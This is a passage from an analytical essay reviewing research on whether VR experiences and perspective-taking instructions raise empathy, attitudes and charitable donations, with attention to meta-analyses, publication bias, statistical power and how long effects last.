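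The evidence from Ventura and colleagues is thin. They pooled nine samples with 335 people in total and measured change from before to after. Only one of the seven articles had a control group. Empathy rose by 0.44 and perspective-taking by 0.51, with confidence intervals of 0.06 to 0.81 and 0.15 to 0.88. Those intervals overlap almost completely, so there is no reason here to think that VR improves one more than the other. The empathy result also combines different scales, so it isn't a clean measure of emotional empathy.

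The perspective-taking figure comes from four samples. Two come from one experiment in which students took the perspective of other students at their own university, which is much easier than taking that of a stranger in a shelter. The third is 35 people caring for relatives or friends with dementia, whose VR session was part of a wider programme. The fourth is 16 medical students who interviewed a virtual patient with breast cancer. Ventura and colleagues report no significant change in that group on either measure, but Canet and Marin-Garcia say the same study found significant effects on both.

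Lee and others had enough results for cognitive empathy (16), but they counted the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, a questionnaire designed for doctors and medical students, as a cognitive measure. Canet and Marin-Garcia object to this classification. The scale's items also cover compassionate care, so a student who became warmer towards patients without understanding them any better could get a higher "cognitive" score.

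Canet and Marin-Garcia's own analysis covered only headset studies about people outside the viewer's own group. Emotional empathy improved by 0.45 across 28 studies, and cognitive empathy by 0.20 across 12, which is not significant. The gap was wider in filmed witnessing experiences, at 0.50 for emotional empathy and 0.04 for cognitive empathy. These results lend some support to Martingano and colleagues, but they don't settle the matter, because the difference between 0.45 and 0.20 is itself not significant and the interval for cognitive empathy reaches almost 0.5.

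People who expect VR to improve understanding usually say it will do so by putting the user in another person's body. But only one of the computer-generated first-person studies measured cognitive empathy, so Canet and Marin-Garcia could not calculate an average effect for them.

The measures may be part of the problem. Six of the 12 cognitive studies used the perspective-taking questions of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which are about general habits, such as whether a person tries to see both sides of a disagreement. Someone could learn a lot about one refugee from five minutes in a headset and still answer those questions the same way. It would be fairer to test the booth by asking visitors why Ruth turned down the distant flat and scoring their answers.

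The confusion also appears in newer work. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a recent review of ways to change empathy, reports for emotional empathy the same estimate and interval that Ventura and colleagues obtained for perspective-taking. Someone apparently copied the numbers under the wrong heading. A charity that relies on a summary of this dispute should check which questionnaire each figure comes from.

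### Results that never reached the average

Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies is skewed toward positive results. To check for this bias, reviewers can use a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its precision. If small studies with weak results are missing, the plot is lopsided. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry statistically, and the "trim and fill" method estimates what the average would be if the missing studies were included.

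Canet and Marin-Garcia describe no formal test for publication bias. They mention funnel plots only as a way to look for outliers in the text comparison. To keep quality high, they also left out the 27 theses, conference papers and book chapters in the earlier reviews. That choice is defensible, but unpublished theses are among the places where null results are most likely to be reported.

Canet and Marin-Garcia's supplement lists two results they couldn't include in their averages. One study measured people's intention to donate money and another measured empathy, but both articles left out the numbers because the effect was not significant. One missing result won't move an average of 21 intention studies or 57 empathy studies by much. The behaviour average rests on only nine studies, so one or two unreported results could matter there.

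Nine samples for empathy and four for perspective-taking are too few to rule out publication bias as a serious threat, although Ventura and colleagues tested for it and concluded that they reasonably could. Egger's test fits a line through the studies, and with only four points it will miss all but the most extreme asymmetry. So the true averages are probably somewhat lower than the published ones, but nobody has estimated the difference well for this set of studies.

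### How many visitors a test would need

Suppose the charity wants to compare its headset with a tablet. The number of people it needs depends on the size of the effect it hopes to detect. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real they have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold,

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² ≈ 15.7 / g²

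where n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because g is squared, an effect a third as large needs about nine times as many people. The table also shows how many headset users would score above the comparison group's average, again assuming a bell curve. With no effect, it would be 50%.

| Effect | g | Headset users above the comparison average | People needed in each group |
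|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the 66 earlier studies | 0.44 | 67% | about 80 |
| Behaviour | 0.14 | 56% | about 800 |
| Groups that viewers may blame | 0.09 | 54% | about 1,900 |

The 85 studies had an average of 138 participants, or 69 per group if there were only two. That is nearly enough to detect an effect of 0.44 reliably, but a study of that size has only about a 13% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14.

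When such a study does succeed, it can also exaggerate the effect. With 69 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.33 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.14, every significant positive result will be more than twice the true size. A fundraiser who looks only at the successful studies will greatly overestimate what headsets do.

Some of the studies closest to the charity's plan are smaller still. Bönsch, Kies and colleagues had 61 volunteers meet a virtual Syrian boy who talked about his experience of the war. The volunteers saw him in a video, in augmented reality or in VR, and the study compared the three groups' donations. With about 20 people in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was nearly 0.9 standard deviations or larger.

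An effect on the charity's own outcome is harder to detect, because a visitor either sets up a monthly payment or doesn't, and a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a score. Suppose 5% of tablet visitors sign up. If willingness to give follows a bell curve and the headset shifts it by 0.14 standard deviations, about 6.6% of headset visitors will sign up. Detecting that difference takes roughly 3,300 visitors in each group. One headset running ten-minute sessions back to back, eight hours a day and seven days a week, would need about ten weeks to cover the headset group.

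Yet the difference could be worth having. For every 1,000 visitors, it means about 16 extra donors, who at £10 each would give £160 a month for as long as they keep paying. When the audience is large, even a small effect can cover the booth's cost. But the charity can't find out whether the booth has such a small effect by trying it on 50 people on a Saturday.

### Experiments with real money

A few researchers have measured donations directly. Kristofferson, Daniels and Morales (2022), in *Using virtual reality to increase charitable donations*, ran three experiments with students, each comparing a 360-degree film watched in a headset with the same film on a large screen. Screen viewers stood in a darkened room and turned the picture with a mouse. This was a harder test than a comparison with an ordinary film, because both groups could look around and had something new to try.

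In the first experiment, the film followed Nisha, a girl in India with a severe cleft lip, before and after surgery. While the students watched, an assistant left an envelope with five one-dollar bills on each desk. Afterwards they learned that the money was theirs and that they could leave any of it in the envelope for the charity Smile Train. In the second experiment, the film put participants in the position of an 11-year-old autistic boy overwhelmed by the noise of a shopping centre. They received five Canadian dollars on arrival so that they would already think of the money as their own. In the third, the film showed a baby rhino drinking from a bottle.

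| Film | Average gift, headset | Average gift, screen | Gave anything, headset | Gave anything, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft lip | $2.19 | $1.72 | 56% | 44% |
| Autism | $3.49 | $2.93 | 79% | 68% |
| Rhino | $1.53 | $0.95 | 64% | 37% |

The headset group gave more every time. Among donors, the average amount was almost the same in both groups, so the headset seems to have increased the share of people who gave but not how much each donor gave. Kristofferson and colleagues report increases of 62%, 20% and 61%. The first figure appears to compare the total from 113 headset viewers with the total from 89 screen viewers, and the increase per person was 27%.

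Kristofferson and colleagues report all three differences as statistically significant, but their main model assumes that the variance of donations equals their mean. In the cleft-lip experiment the variance was more than twice the mean, which makes the reported p-value too small. A plain comparison of the published averages gives p-values of about 0.14, 0.11 and 0.05. They say, however, that the additional tests in their supplement agree with the main analysis. Pooling the three experiments gives a g of about 0.26, with an interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.44. So the headset probably raised donations, though no single experiment shows it convincingly.

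On average, intentions change more than behaviour, but the experiments' other measures don't follow that pattern. After the headset, students in the first two experiments were no more willing to do things like visit the charity's website or sign up for its newsletter. In the rhino experiment, headset viewers felt much more strongly that the animal was in the same space as them (5.65 against 4.13 on a seven-point scale), but that feeling did not explain the larger gifts.

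Sooter and Ugazio (2023), in *Virtual reality for philanthropy*, found something similar with the International Committee of the Red Cross, adapting one of its VR experiences and comparing it with an on-screen version. Headset users donated more real money and said they were more likely to become regular donors. They also felt sadder and more moved, and showed more physiological arousal, but the rise in arousal was not correlated with the rise in donations. Together with the rhino result, this makes it hard to argue that people give because the headset arouses them or makes the scene feel real. Interest or novelty might explain the donations just as well, and novelty would wear off as headsets became familiar.

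A third team, Li and others, reported that VR raised both the likelihood and the amount of donations compared with traditional advertising, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Current Issue Summary* (2024), which covers its journal. Canet and Marin-Garcia record that this team used the same autism film as Kristofferson and colleagues, so the two results are less independent than they look. A 2022 experiment by Martingano and others, in which some participants listened to an audiobook or sat in a waiting room, was less encouraging. Their article's title refers to the "limited benefits" of 360-degree VR films for empathy and giving.

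More recent work gives another reason not to treat empathy as a proxy for helping. In *Empathy in action* (2026), 64 adults played a 15-minute VR game in which they helped a boy find his lost dog. Afterwards they scored higher on altruistic attitudes and lower on empathy than before. The study had no comparison group, so either change might have come from answering the same questions twice, and nobody measured what the players did next. Still, whether a charity judged the game a success would have depended on whether it measured empathy or altruism.

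Whether any of this helps a charity depends on what it costs. Kristofferson and colleagues cite VR appeals that cost BirdLife International £40,000 and Charity: Water more than $100,000. In the cleft-lip experiment, the headset raised 47 cents more per viewer. At that rate, a $100,000 production would need over 200,000 viewers to earn back its cost, not counting headsets or staff. The students could give at most five dollars, out of money an experimenter had just handed them. A booth that signs up monthly donors could raise far more per viewer, but it would be asking visitors for their own money.

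## Whether empathy can be induced reliably

Immersive perspective-taking relies on an idea much older than VR, that people who imagine what someone in trouble is going through will feel more for that person and therefore help more. Psychologists tested this for decades with tape recordings, printed stories and a paragraph of instructions, and VR researchers such as Herrera and colleagues built on their work. Instructions to imagine another person's experience probably have much less effect than most of those psychologists assumed.

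### Batson's procedure

In many of the best-known experiments, the psychologist Daniel Batson was testing what he calls the empathy-altruism hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, which he explains in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes this concern as feeling for someone rather than feeling what they feel.

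Batson used instructions to make participants feel different amounts of concern for the same person. Before participants heard or read about someone in need, whom the researchers presented as real, some received an imagine-other instruction to concentrate on that person's feelings. Others received an imagine-self instruction to concentrate on how they would feel in that person's place. A third group had to remain objective and not get caught up in the person's feelings. Afterwards, everyone rated their own emotions, usually from 1 to 7. The score for empathic concern was the average rating for words such as "sympathetic", "compassionate" and "tender", which were scattered among unrelated ones.

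Many of the experiments ended with a chance to help. *Empathy altruism*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes one in which students listened to a radio-style interview about Carol, who had broken her legs in a car accident, had fallen far behind at college and might drop out. The students could then offer to help her catch up. Batson's team also varied how easily a student could avoid Carol in future. Someone who helps only to stop feeling bad should decline if avoiding her is easy, whereas someone who cares about her should help anyway. Most students who had imagined Carol's feelings helped in both situations. Students who had tried to stay objective often declined when avoiding her was easy.

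### The missing group

Suppose the imagining group averages 5.7 for concern and the objective group 5.0. If people who simply hear the story would also average 5.0, imagining has raised concern. If they would average 5.7, imagining has had no effect, and the instruction to be objective has suppressed concern they would otherwise have felt. The gap is 0.7 in both cases, so telling them apart requires a group without instructions, which most of the experiments didn't have.

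The flaw mattered less for Batson's own research. He wanted to know what people do when they feel more or less concern, so it hardly mattered whether the instructions raised concern in one group or lowered it in the other. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to make the public more empathetic, because a charity can't use a technique that only increases empathy compared with people who were told to stay detached.

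In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020), McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and two colleagues reviewed the literature to separate the two possibilities. They collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers, including unpublished work. Of these, 107 compared imagine-other with remain-objective instructions. Only 34 involved a group that received no instruction, received an irrelevant one, or was told to behave normally.

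| Comparison | Number | Hedges' g (95% interval) | Range over nine estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other against no instruction | 18 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| No instruction against remain-objective | 13 | 0.45 (0.35 to 0.55) | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Imagine-other against remain-objective | 107 | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.76) | 0.05 to 0.68 |
| Imagine-self against remain-objective | 17 | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.75) | 0.34 to 0.65 |
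| Imagine-other against imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | −0.03 to 0.12 |

Telling people to imagine the other person's feelings raised concern by g = 0.08, which is not statistically significant. Telling them to stay objective lowered it by g = 0.45. The objectivity instruction therefore accounts for about 85% of the 0.53 gap between the two conditions.

Only three experiments compared imagine-self instructions with no instructions, too few for McAuliffe and colleagues to average. The experiments' results were 0.06, 0.08 and −0.21. This comparison is the closest match to what the visitor does in the charity's flat, so there is almost no evidence on whether imagine-self instructions alone induce empathy.

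The two kinds of imagining hardly differ, but the instructions may have been less distinct than they sound. The imagine-self instructions from a 1997 experiment, as McAuliffe and colleagues quote them, end by asking participants to concentrate on how the person interviewed feels. This may be a copying error, but if participants did read that wording, some of them were doing both kinds of imagining.

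### How much could publication bias explain?

The most studied comparison, between imagine-other and remain-objective instructions, is also the least trustworthy. Of the 107 experiments that made this comparison, 90 found a significant difference, which is more than their sample sizes can easily explain. Many of Batson's experiments had 20 to 40 people in each group and effect sizes of around 1.

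McAuliffe and colleagues put each set of results through eight corrections for bias, as well as the ordinary average. The harshest, called PET, allows for missing small studies by fitting a line through the results,

gᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × SEᵢ

where gᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. The intercept b₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. For imagine-other against remain-objective, PET gives 0.05, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.23. A close relative called PEESE uses the square of the standard error and gives 0.38. Two other methods barely change the original 0.68.

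These estimates are uncomfortably far apart, and no statistical test can show which correction is right. McAuliffe and colleagues use logic to choose between them. People without instructions feel clearly more concern than people who are trying to be objective, and people who imagine feel at least as much as people without instructions. So imagining must produce clearly more concern than trying to be objective, and an estimate near zero can't be right. Their argument seems to me only as sound as the 13 comparisons it rests on, and PET doesn't find a significant effect there either, although its estimate is still 0.36.

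The corrections matter much less for estimates of how much imagining adds compared with no instruction, which is the question a charity would ask. All nine estimates lie between 0.03 and 0.10. The individual experiments were too small to detect an effect of that size. Detecting it would take about 2,450 people in each group, and the median experiment had 125 in total. Pooled, however, the experiments make an effect much above 0.17 unlikely.

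"Digital altruists", a preregistered 2018 experiment by McAuliffe, McCullough and others, supports the same reading. The 166 people who received no instruction averaged 5.67 out of 7 for concern, and the 169 who tried to stay objective averaged 5.07 (g = 0.51). People given imagine-other instructions averaged 0.19 standard deviations above the no-instruction group, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.41, so imagining may have helped a little. The scale had room for a larger rise, since its top was 1.2 standard deviations above the no-instruction average.

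### What defenders can say

Michael McCullough, who worked on both projects, offers a gloomy interpretation but also a cheerful one, that people may take a needy person's perspective so readily that trying to do so adds nothing. He suggests this in *Empathy*, a blog post about the meta-analysis. McAuliffe and colleagues go further and see the result as favorable to Batson. They reason that if people feel concern by default, altruistic motives probably lie behind much everyday helping and are not just a product of the laboratory. That inference depends on Batson's other claim, that concern produces altruism.

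Another defence is that a paragraph of instructions is a weak intervention. Participants have little reason to try hard, and a more demanding exercise might work better. Some researchers have reported more concern and helping after compassion training, in which people practise caring about others over a longer period. McAuliffe and colleagues point out that these gains may disappear when the training is compared with an active control, which suggests that some trainees were responding to what they thought the researchers wanted.

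A headset is also a stronger tool than a written instruction, so the null result for instructions doesn't show that the booth would fail. But Canet and Marin-Garcia found no significant advantage for headsets over ordinary perspective-taking, which may itself be little better than hearing the story. The charity should therefore also compare the booth with a group that hears Ruth's story without being prompted to imagine anything.

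The most promising defence is that people may already feel about as much for someone like Carol as they are going to. Nearly all the experiments presented one sympathetic person who deserved help, mostly to Western students. Some experiments suggest that instructions increase empathy more in participants who are less agreeable or less inclined to feel concern. Instructions might also have more effect when the person in need is someone the public tends to blame, such as Ruth.

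McAuliffe and colleagues found that people feel concern by default, but they left out experiments about people whom participants knew to be fictional. Their finding may not apply to a visitor who knows that Ruth is a composite played by a language model.

### Pigs and digital workers

*Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) tested whether perspective-taking instructions work better for targets who usually get less sympathy. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 271 Americans read about a farmed pig's crowded confinement and slaughter. In the second, 273 read about an "emulation", an imagined future AI made by scanning a human brain. It worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions until its owners shut it down as obsolete. Both experiments included the group that most earlier experiments lacked.

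| Average score, from 1 to 7 | Imagine | No instruction | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern for the pig | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 |
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Empathic concern for the emulation | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

In both experiments, empathic concern in the group with no instruction fell between the other two groups. The instruction to imagine accounted for about half the gap between those two groups for the pig, and two-fifths for the emulation. Ladak and colleagues conclude that the instructions partly encourage perspective-taking and partly suppress it, a more favorable conclusion about perspective-taking than the meta-analysis reached. The evidence is weak, however. With about 90 people in each group, neither increase over the no-instruction group was statistically significant, and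 the increase for the emulation was only about 0.14 standard deviations.

Moral attitudes didn't change significantly in either experiment. People who had imagined the emulation's life gave it slightly less moral concern than the other groups did, but the difference is far too small to mean anything. Readers found the emulation story hard to believe, rating it 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the pig story.

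Ladak and colleagues tested whether perspective-taking had opposing effects that might be cancelling out. Participants who imagined the target's perspective reported more empathic concern and a stronger sense of overlap with the target than those who stayed objective, and both feelings were associated with more favourable moral attitudes. Once the researchers held those two feelings constant, staying objective was associated with more favourable attitudes on several measures, perhaps because detached readers paid more attention to the facts about confinement. The experiments can't establish what caused these patterns, because the researchers didn't assign people to feel a particular amount of concern. Soft-hearted participants may have felt more concern and already held more favourable attitudes. In the pig experiment, the link between empathic concern and speciesism, the view that animals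 matter less than humans, disappeared when the researchers controlled for personal distress.

### One victim, or a number

The charity is also betting that showing Ruth in the shelter will work better than showing a chart. Fundraisers have long believed that one identifiable person draws more help than statistics about thousands, and psychologists seemed to have confirmed it.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested a very weak form of the idea. They told people nothing personal about the victim and varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In the laboratory, people were more willing to compensate someone who had lost money if that person had already been chosen. In a field experiment, people gave more towards housing for a needy family if the organisers had already selected the family.

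In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) compared giving to a named child with giving in response to statistics about hunger. They also taught some people about the tendency to favour a single identified victim. Those people gave less to the child and no more to the statistical victims, so the lesson reduced giving overall. In *The identified victim effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that identifying a single victim increased giving, but naming the members of a group made essentially no difference.

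These results have replicated poorly. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 work and found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with an effect size of 0.000. The upper end of the interval corresponds to a g of only about 0.11. A preregistered replication of one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments, with 2,003 Americans, found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

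The earlier literature as a whole looks weak. In a signed peer review, Gilad Feldman describes a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, who pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 (a g of about 0.10). The largest study, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004. When Feldman and his colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and corrected for publication bias, the average fell to 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

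Defenders can point out that Feldman himself calls the repeat of the 2007 study conceptual, meaning that it tested the same idea without copying every detail of the original. A failure with named children also doesn't directly refute Small and Loewenstein's housing experiment, which tested whether it mattered that the victim had already been chosen. But the charity shouldn't expect more donations merely because Ruth has a name and a face. Any increase would have to come from what she tells visitors or how she answers them.

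### Does reading fiction help?

Short stories are an even cheaper way to induce perspective-taking than a headset. In 2013 Kidd and Castano reported in *Science* that people who had just read a few pages of literary fiction did better than those who had read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing on tests of identifying what others think or feel. One such test was to pick the right emotion for a photograph of someone's eyes.

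Panero and colleagues tried to reproduce Kidd and Castano's result with 792 people in 2016 and found no advantage for literary fiction. Kidd and Castano reasonably objected that the replication included people who had hardly read the texts, but a large project that repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* later failed to reproduce the result too. When Dodell-Feder and Tamir pooled 14 experiments on fiction in general in 2018, they found a small average benefit (g of about 0.15). Reading a few pages of a good novel may therefore help a little, but not reliably. The eyes test also measures how well people recognize emotions, so a better score wouldn't show that the reader cared more about anyone.

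### From feeling to helping

People who report more empathic concern tend to help more. Across published studies, the correlation between empathy and charitable giving is about 0.25, so differences in empathy are associated with about 6% of the variation in giving. Fultz and colleagues (1986) found a positive relationship between empathy and helping even when participants believed that nobody, including the person in need, would know if they refused. This makes it harder to argue that empathetic people help only to avoid looking callous.

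Showing that greater concern causes more helping is harder. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, repeated Fultz's second experiment in a preregistered study of 280 undergraduates. They used perspective-taking instructions to vary empathy for a lonely stranger, and varied whether participants thought their decision would stay anonymous. The instructions mostly changed the feelings they were meant to change. They did not significantly change helping, although participants who felt more empathy again helped more.

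McCauley and colleagues call this a partially successful replication. That is fair to the hypothesis, but a fundraiser would find little encouragement in the result. If the groups were equal, each had about 140 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.33 standard deviations but not a smaller one, so the instructions might still have increased helping slightly.

*Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports a similar result from a very different task. In three experiments, 1,188 people chose repeatedly between two options with unknown odds, trying to learn which would benefit a real person in need. Manipulating their empathy had no effect on how well they learned. Evidence that people with more empathic concern learned better was mixed within each experiment, and the researchers concluded that the two were correlated but found no sign of causation.

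Imagining oneself in someone else's position may not even produce fairness. In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues let participants divide two tasks, one clearly more pleasant, between themselves and another person. In the first of two experiments, imagining themselves in the other person's place made little difference to how participants divided the tasks.

One recent preregistered experiment points the other way. In it, 303 students read posts by people who had had a bad but not terrible experience, either with perspective-taking instructions or with none. The instructions did not affect empathic concern or any other empathic emotion, yet students who received them were more likely to write the person a note. Perhaps thinking about someone's situation gives people something to say, even if it doesn't make them feel more. The instructions may also have hinted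 that a considerate response was expected, and writing a note is a much smaller sacrifice than giving ten pounds a month.

There is good evidence that people feel concern when they pay attention to a sympathetic person in need, and fairly good evidence that trying to stay detached reduces it. People who feel more concern also help more. The evidence is weak for the two claims that an empathy machine depends on: that asking people to imagine harder makes them feel more concern, and that making them feel more concern gets them to help.

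The charity's main difficulty may be getting people to stop at all. McAuliffe and colleagues note that people often avoid situations where they expect to feel concern, because they know they may have to give up time or money. The shopper who crosses to the other side of the walkway never hears Ruth's story. If the headset makes that person curious enough to stop, it could raise more money than a leaflet without making anyone more empathetic than the story alone would.

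## Whether the change lasts

A shopper who stops out of curiosity and sets up a monthly payment can cancel it the following week. To judge how likely that is, the charity needs studies that followed up with people later, but Canet and Marin-Garcia left all such measurements out of their averages. They excluded altogether a study by Ingram, Espelage and colleagues (2019) of a VR bullying-prevention programme for 118 American pupils, because it measured the effect a week later but not immediately afterwards.

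It is reasonable not to average results measured after five minutes with results measured after eight weeks, because the averages would have been hard to interpret. But the case for lasting change then depends on a handful of separate studies. The best documented is by Herrera and colleagues.

### Becoming Homeless

Both experiments used a simulation called *Becoming Homeless*. The participant has lost their job and chooses what to sell from their flat to cover the rent, but the money falls short. They move into their car until a police officer finds them and the city impounds it. They then spend the night on a bus, where one stranger crowds them and another may steal their backpack. Other homeless passengers explain how they came to be there. The participant's choices don't change the outcome.

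Study 1 began with 130 people, most of them young, from a university and the surrounding San Francisco Bay Area. About half experienced a story through a headset, while the others read a first-person version and imagined it happening to them. Each version took about 15 minutes. The researchers emailed surveys after two, four and eight weeks, with links that expired in 24 hours, and gave a $100 gift card to people who completed all four parts of the study. They excluded two people because of technical problems and 11 who missed a survey, which left 117, an unusually small loss over two months.

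All the evidence about duration comes from the 117 people in Study 1, because the researchers measured everyone in Study 2 only once, straight afterwards. Study 2 was larger and more varied. The researchers analysed data from 439 of 452 people aged 15 to 88, and recruited more than half of them at places such as museums, schools and senior centres. They also added a group that used a desktop computer and a group that read facts and statistics.

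### What the follow-ups found

Herrera and colleagues concluded that the headset group's extra empathy faded while its more favourable attitudes lasted. In an earlier experiment, published by Batson and others in 1997, people who had imagined a convicted murderer's feelings at first viewed murderers no more favourably than people who had stayed objective. One to two weeks later, their views were more favourable than the objective group's. Batson suggested that an attitude can last longer than the emotion that produced it.

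The published averages fit that conclusion badly.

| Average score | Straight after | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (out of 9), headset | 6.56 | 6.54 | 6.40 | 6.35 |
| Attitudes (out of 9), written story | 6.39 | 5.98 | 6.00 | 6.07 |
| Empathy (out of 7), headset | 5.29 | 4.90 | 4.87 | 4.99 |
| Empathy (out of 7), written story | 4.80 | 4.57 | 4.53 | 4.43 |

The gap in attitudes was widest at two weeks, at 0.56 points, and had halved by week eight. A plain comparison at week eight gives a g of about 0.21, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.57, so chance could easily explain the remaining gap. The gap in empathy was 0.49 points at the start and 0.56 at the end, although it had supposedly disappeared. A plain comparison at week eight is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01).

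The confusion probably comes from the statistical model. Without its finer terms, it is

score = b₀ + b₁V + b₂t + b₃Vt

where V is 1 for headset users and 0 for readers, and t is the time since the experience. The gap between the groups straight afterwards is b₁, and b₃ is how fast that gap changes. For empathy, the initial gap was significant and the later change in it was not. That means the researchers found no clear sign of the gap closing, which is quite different from finding that it had closed. For attitudes, the course over time did differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.033 after a correction), mainly because readers' attitudes dropped in the first two weeks and headset users' attitudes didn't.

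Even so, the study is not good evidence of lasting empathy. The researchers measured several outcomes four times each, so one p-value of 0.01 could be due to chance. They also asked people how softhearted or compassionate they had felt during the experience. If the later surveys kept that wording, people at week eight were recalling how they had felt earlier.

The attitude result has a different weakness, because nobody measured attitudes beforehand and Study 1 had no group that did neither task. Average attitudes fell in both groups after the first day and may have returned to their starting level by week eight. The data support only the claim that headset users' attitudes held up better than readers' for the first couple of weeks.

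The other late results are weaker still. On a picture scale running from ape to human, headset users placed homeless people at 91 out of 100 after eight weeks and readers placed them at 87, but the difference in trend had a p-value of 0.051. Participants also wrote to an elected official about homelessness at two weeks and again at eight. In the first letter, headset users wrote "we" and "our" slightly more often (2.1% of words against 1.4%). Each letter was tested on seven categories of words, and this was the only significant difference in the 14 tests, so it could easily be luck.

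At four weeks the researchers asked about Measure B, a real proposal for affordable housing. They report slightly more support among headset users (p = 0.08) and write in their discussion that readers' support for such measures had fallen significantly. But readers' average support was 4.09 out of 5 for an earlier housing proposal on the first day and 4.14 for Measure B four weeks later.

### The petition came first

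The study's most persuasive result is that headset users were more likely to sign a petition for affordable housing. The researchers left each participant alone with the petition and a reminder that it would raise their taxes. In Study 1, 82% of headset users signed (49 of 60), compared with 61% of readers (35 of 57). In Study 2, 85% signed after using the headset, 66% after the desktop version and 63% after the written story. Mado, Herrera and colleagues (2021) again found that people who had been through the homelessness simulation signed more often than a control group.

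However, every participant received that petition straight after the experience, and nobody was offered a second one at week eight. A signature given within minutes is real behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Yet Herrera and colleagues write in their conclusion that headset users had better attitudes and signed more "over the course of eight weeks". Stanford University's press release, *Virtual reality can help make people more compassionate compared to other media*, describes both experiments as two months long and quotes Bailenson calling the research "longitudinal evidence that VR changes attitudes and behaviors".

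For the charity, the fact sheet in Study 2 may matter more than the delay. The sheet was a packet of statistics, tables and pie charts. Of the 107 people who read it, 80 (75%) signed. The rate was about 10 percentage points higher in the headset group (interval roughly zero to 21), a difference Herrera and colleagues count as not significant. People who read the facts felt less empathy and less closeness to homeless people than the other groups, yet they signed more often than those who had imagined being homeless. Herrera and colleagues conclude that empathy is unlikely to have produced the signatures.

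Donations don't help show whether the change lasts, because people also made them right after the experience, and they didn't differ significantly between groups in either experiment. In Study 2, about 70% of people gave the full $10 on offer, which left little room for any version to increase donations.

### Other studies that waited

Herrera and colleagues describe two earlier experiments about nature that followed up with participants after a week. In one, people who had cut down a virtual tree kept their stronger environmental intentions for the week, while the effect wore off in people who had imagined doing so or watched a video. In the other, people who had taken on the body of a cow or a coral felt closer to nature than people who had watched a video, but the difference faded within the week.

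Phillips, Jarden and Bowles (2024), in *A study of virtual reality and the empathetic experience*, tested *Clouds Over Sidra* on 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a school in Melbourne. Of these, 63 watched it in a headset and 53 on a projected whiteboard display. Empathy rose immediately by about the same amount in both groups, but the increase had disappeared two weeks later, even though the pupils were studying refugees in class at the time.

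The study provides little evidence about headsets as such. Classes got headsets partly based on whether the devices had been charged, and only 77 pupils completed the last survey. The immediate rise may also have overstated the real change. Pupils answered the same questions twice within minutes with the researcher in the room, then a third time without her, when some may have stopped giving the answer they thought she wanted.

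In *Virtual Immersive Contact*, Branham (2024) studied 113 people in the Central African Republic during an armed conflict between largely Christian and largely Muslim groups. A VR encounter increased Christian participants' empathic concern for Muslims and their intention to donate to a Muslim family. Branham measured participants again after five days, but her abstract doesn't report those results separately from the immediate ones. She also found that other variables explained most of the link between empathy and helping.

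Herrera and Bailenson returned to VR perspective-taking in *Virtual reality perspective-taking at scale* (2021) to test whether having virtual hands and choosing their skin tone changed how people behaved afterwards. They did not set out to explain how long any change lasts. Cogburn and colleagues followed up after 14 weeks, but by then every student had taken an anti-racism course, so the effects of the delay and the course cannot be separated.

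Newer studies have mostly tried longer programmes with teenagers. At a conference in May 2026, Wang, Hui and colleagues presented *Effects of a Gamified Virtual Reality Intervention on Prosocial Behavior and Well-Being*, a randomised trial of a four-week VR game. They reported that the benefits lasted a month after the game ended, but their summary contains no figures and doesn't describe the comparison group.

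A conference poster and a later talk, apparently on the same trial, give conflicting accounts of whether the empathy produced by VR lasts, which is a good reason to wait for the full article. Martingano, Henritze and colleagues (2020) reported in the poster, *Virtual Reality Increases Empathy but Not Donations Towards Child Refugees*, that the empathy "persists over time". Martingano (2021) called the increase temporary in the talk, *The Limited Benefits of Using Virtual Reality 360-Videos to Promote Empathy*. Both reported that VR did not raise real donations.

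The longest follow-ups come from a randomised trial in three secondary schools in Lagos (Lansford, Anifowose and Okonkwo, 2025). Pupils took part in a VR game jam, an event at which teams design prototypes together, and had guided conversations about ethnic identity as part of it. Their empathy and compassion rose and stayed higher for up to six months. But the pupils had talked about discrimination and built something about it, so the gain can't be credited to wearing a headset.

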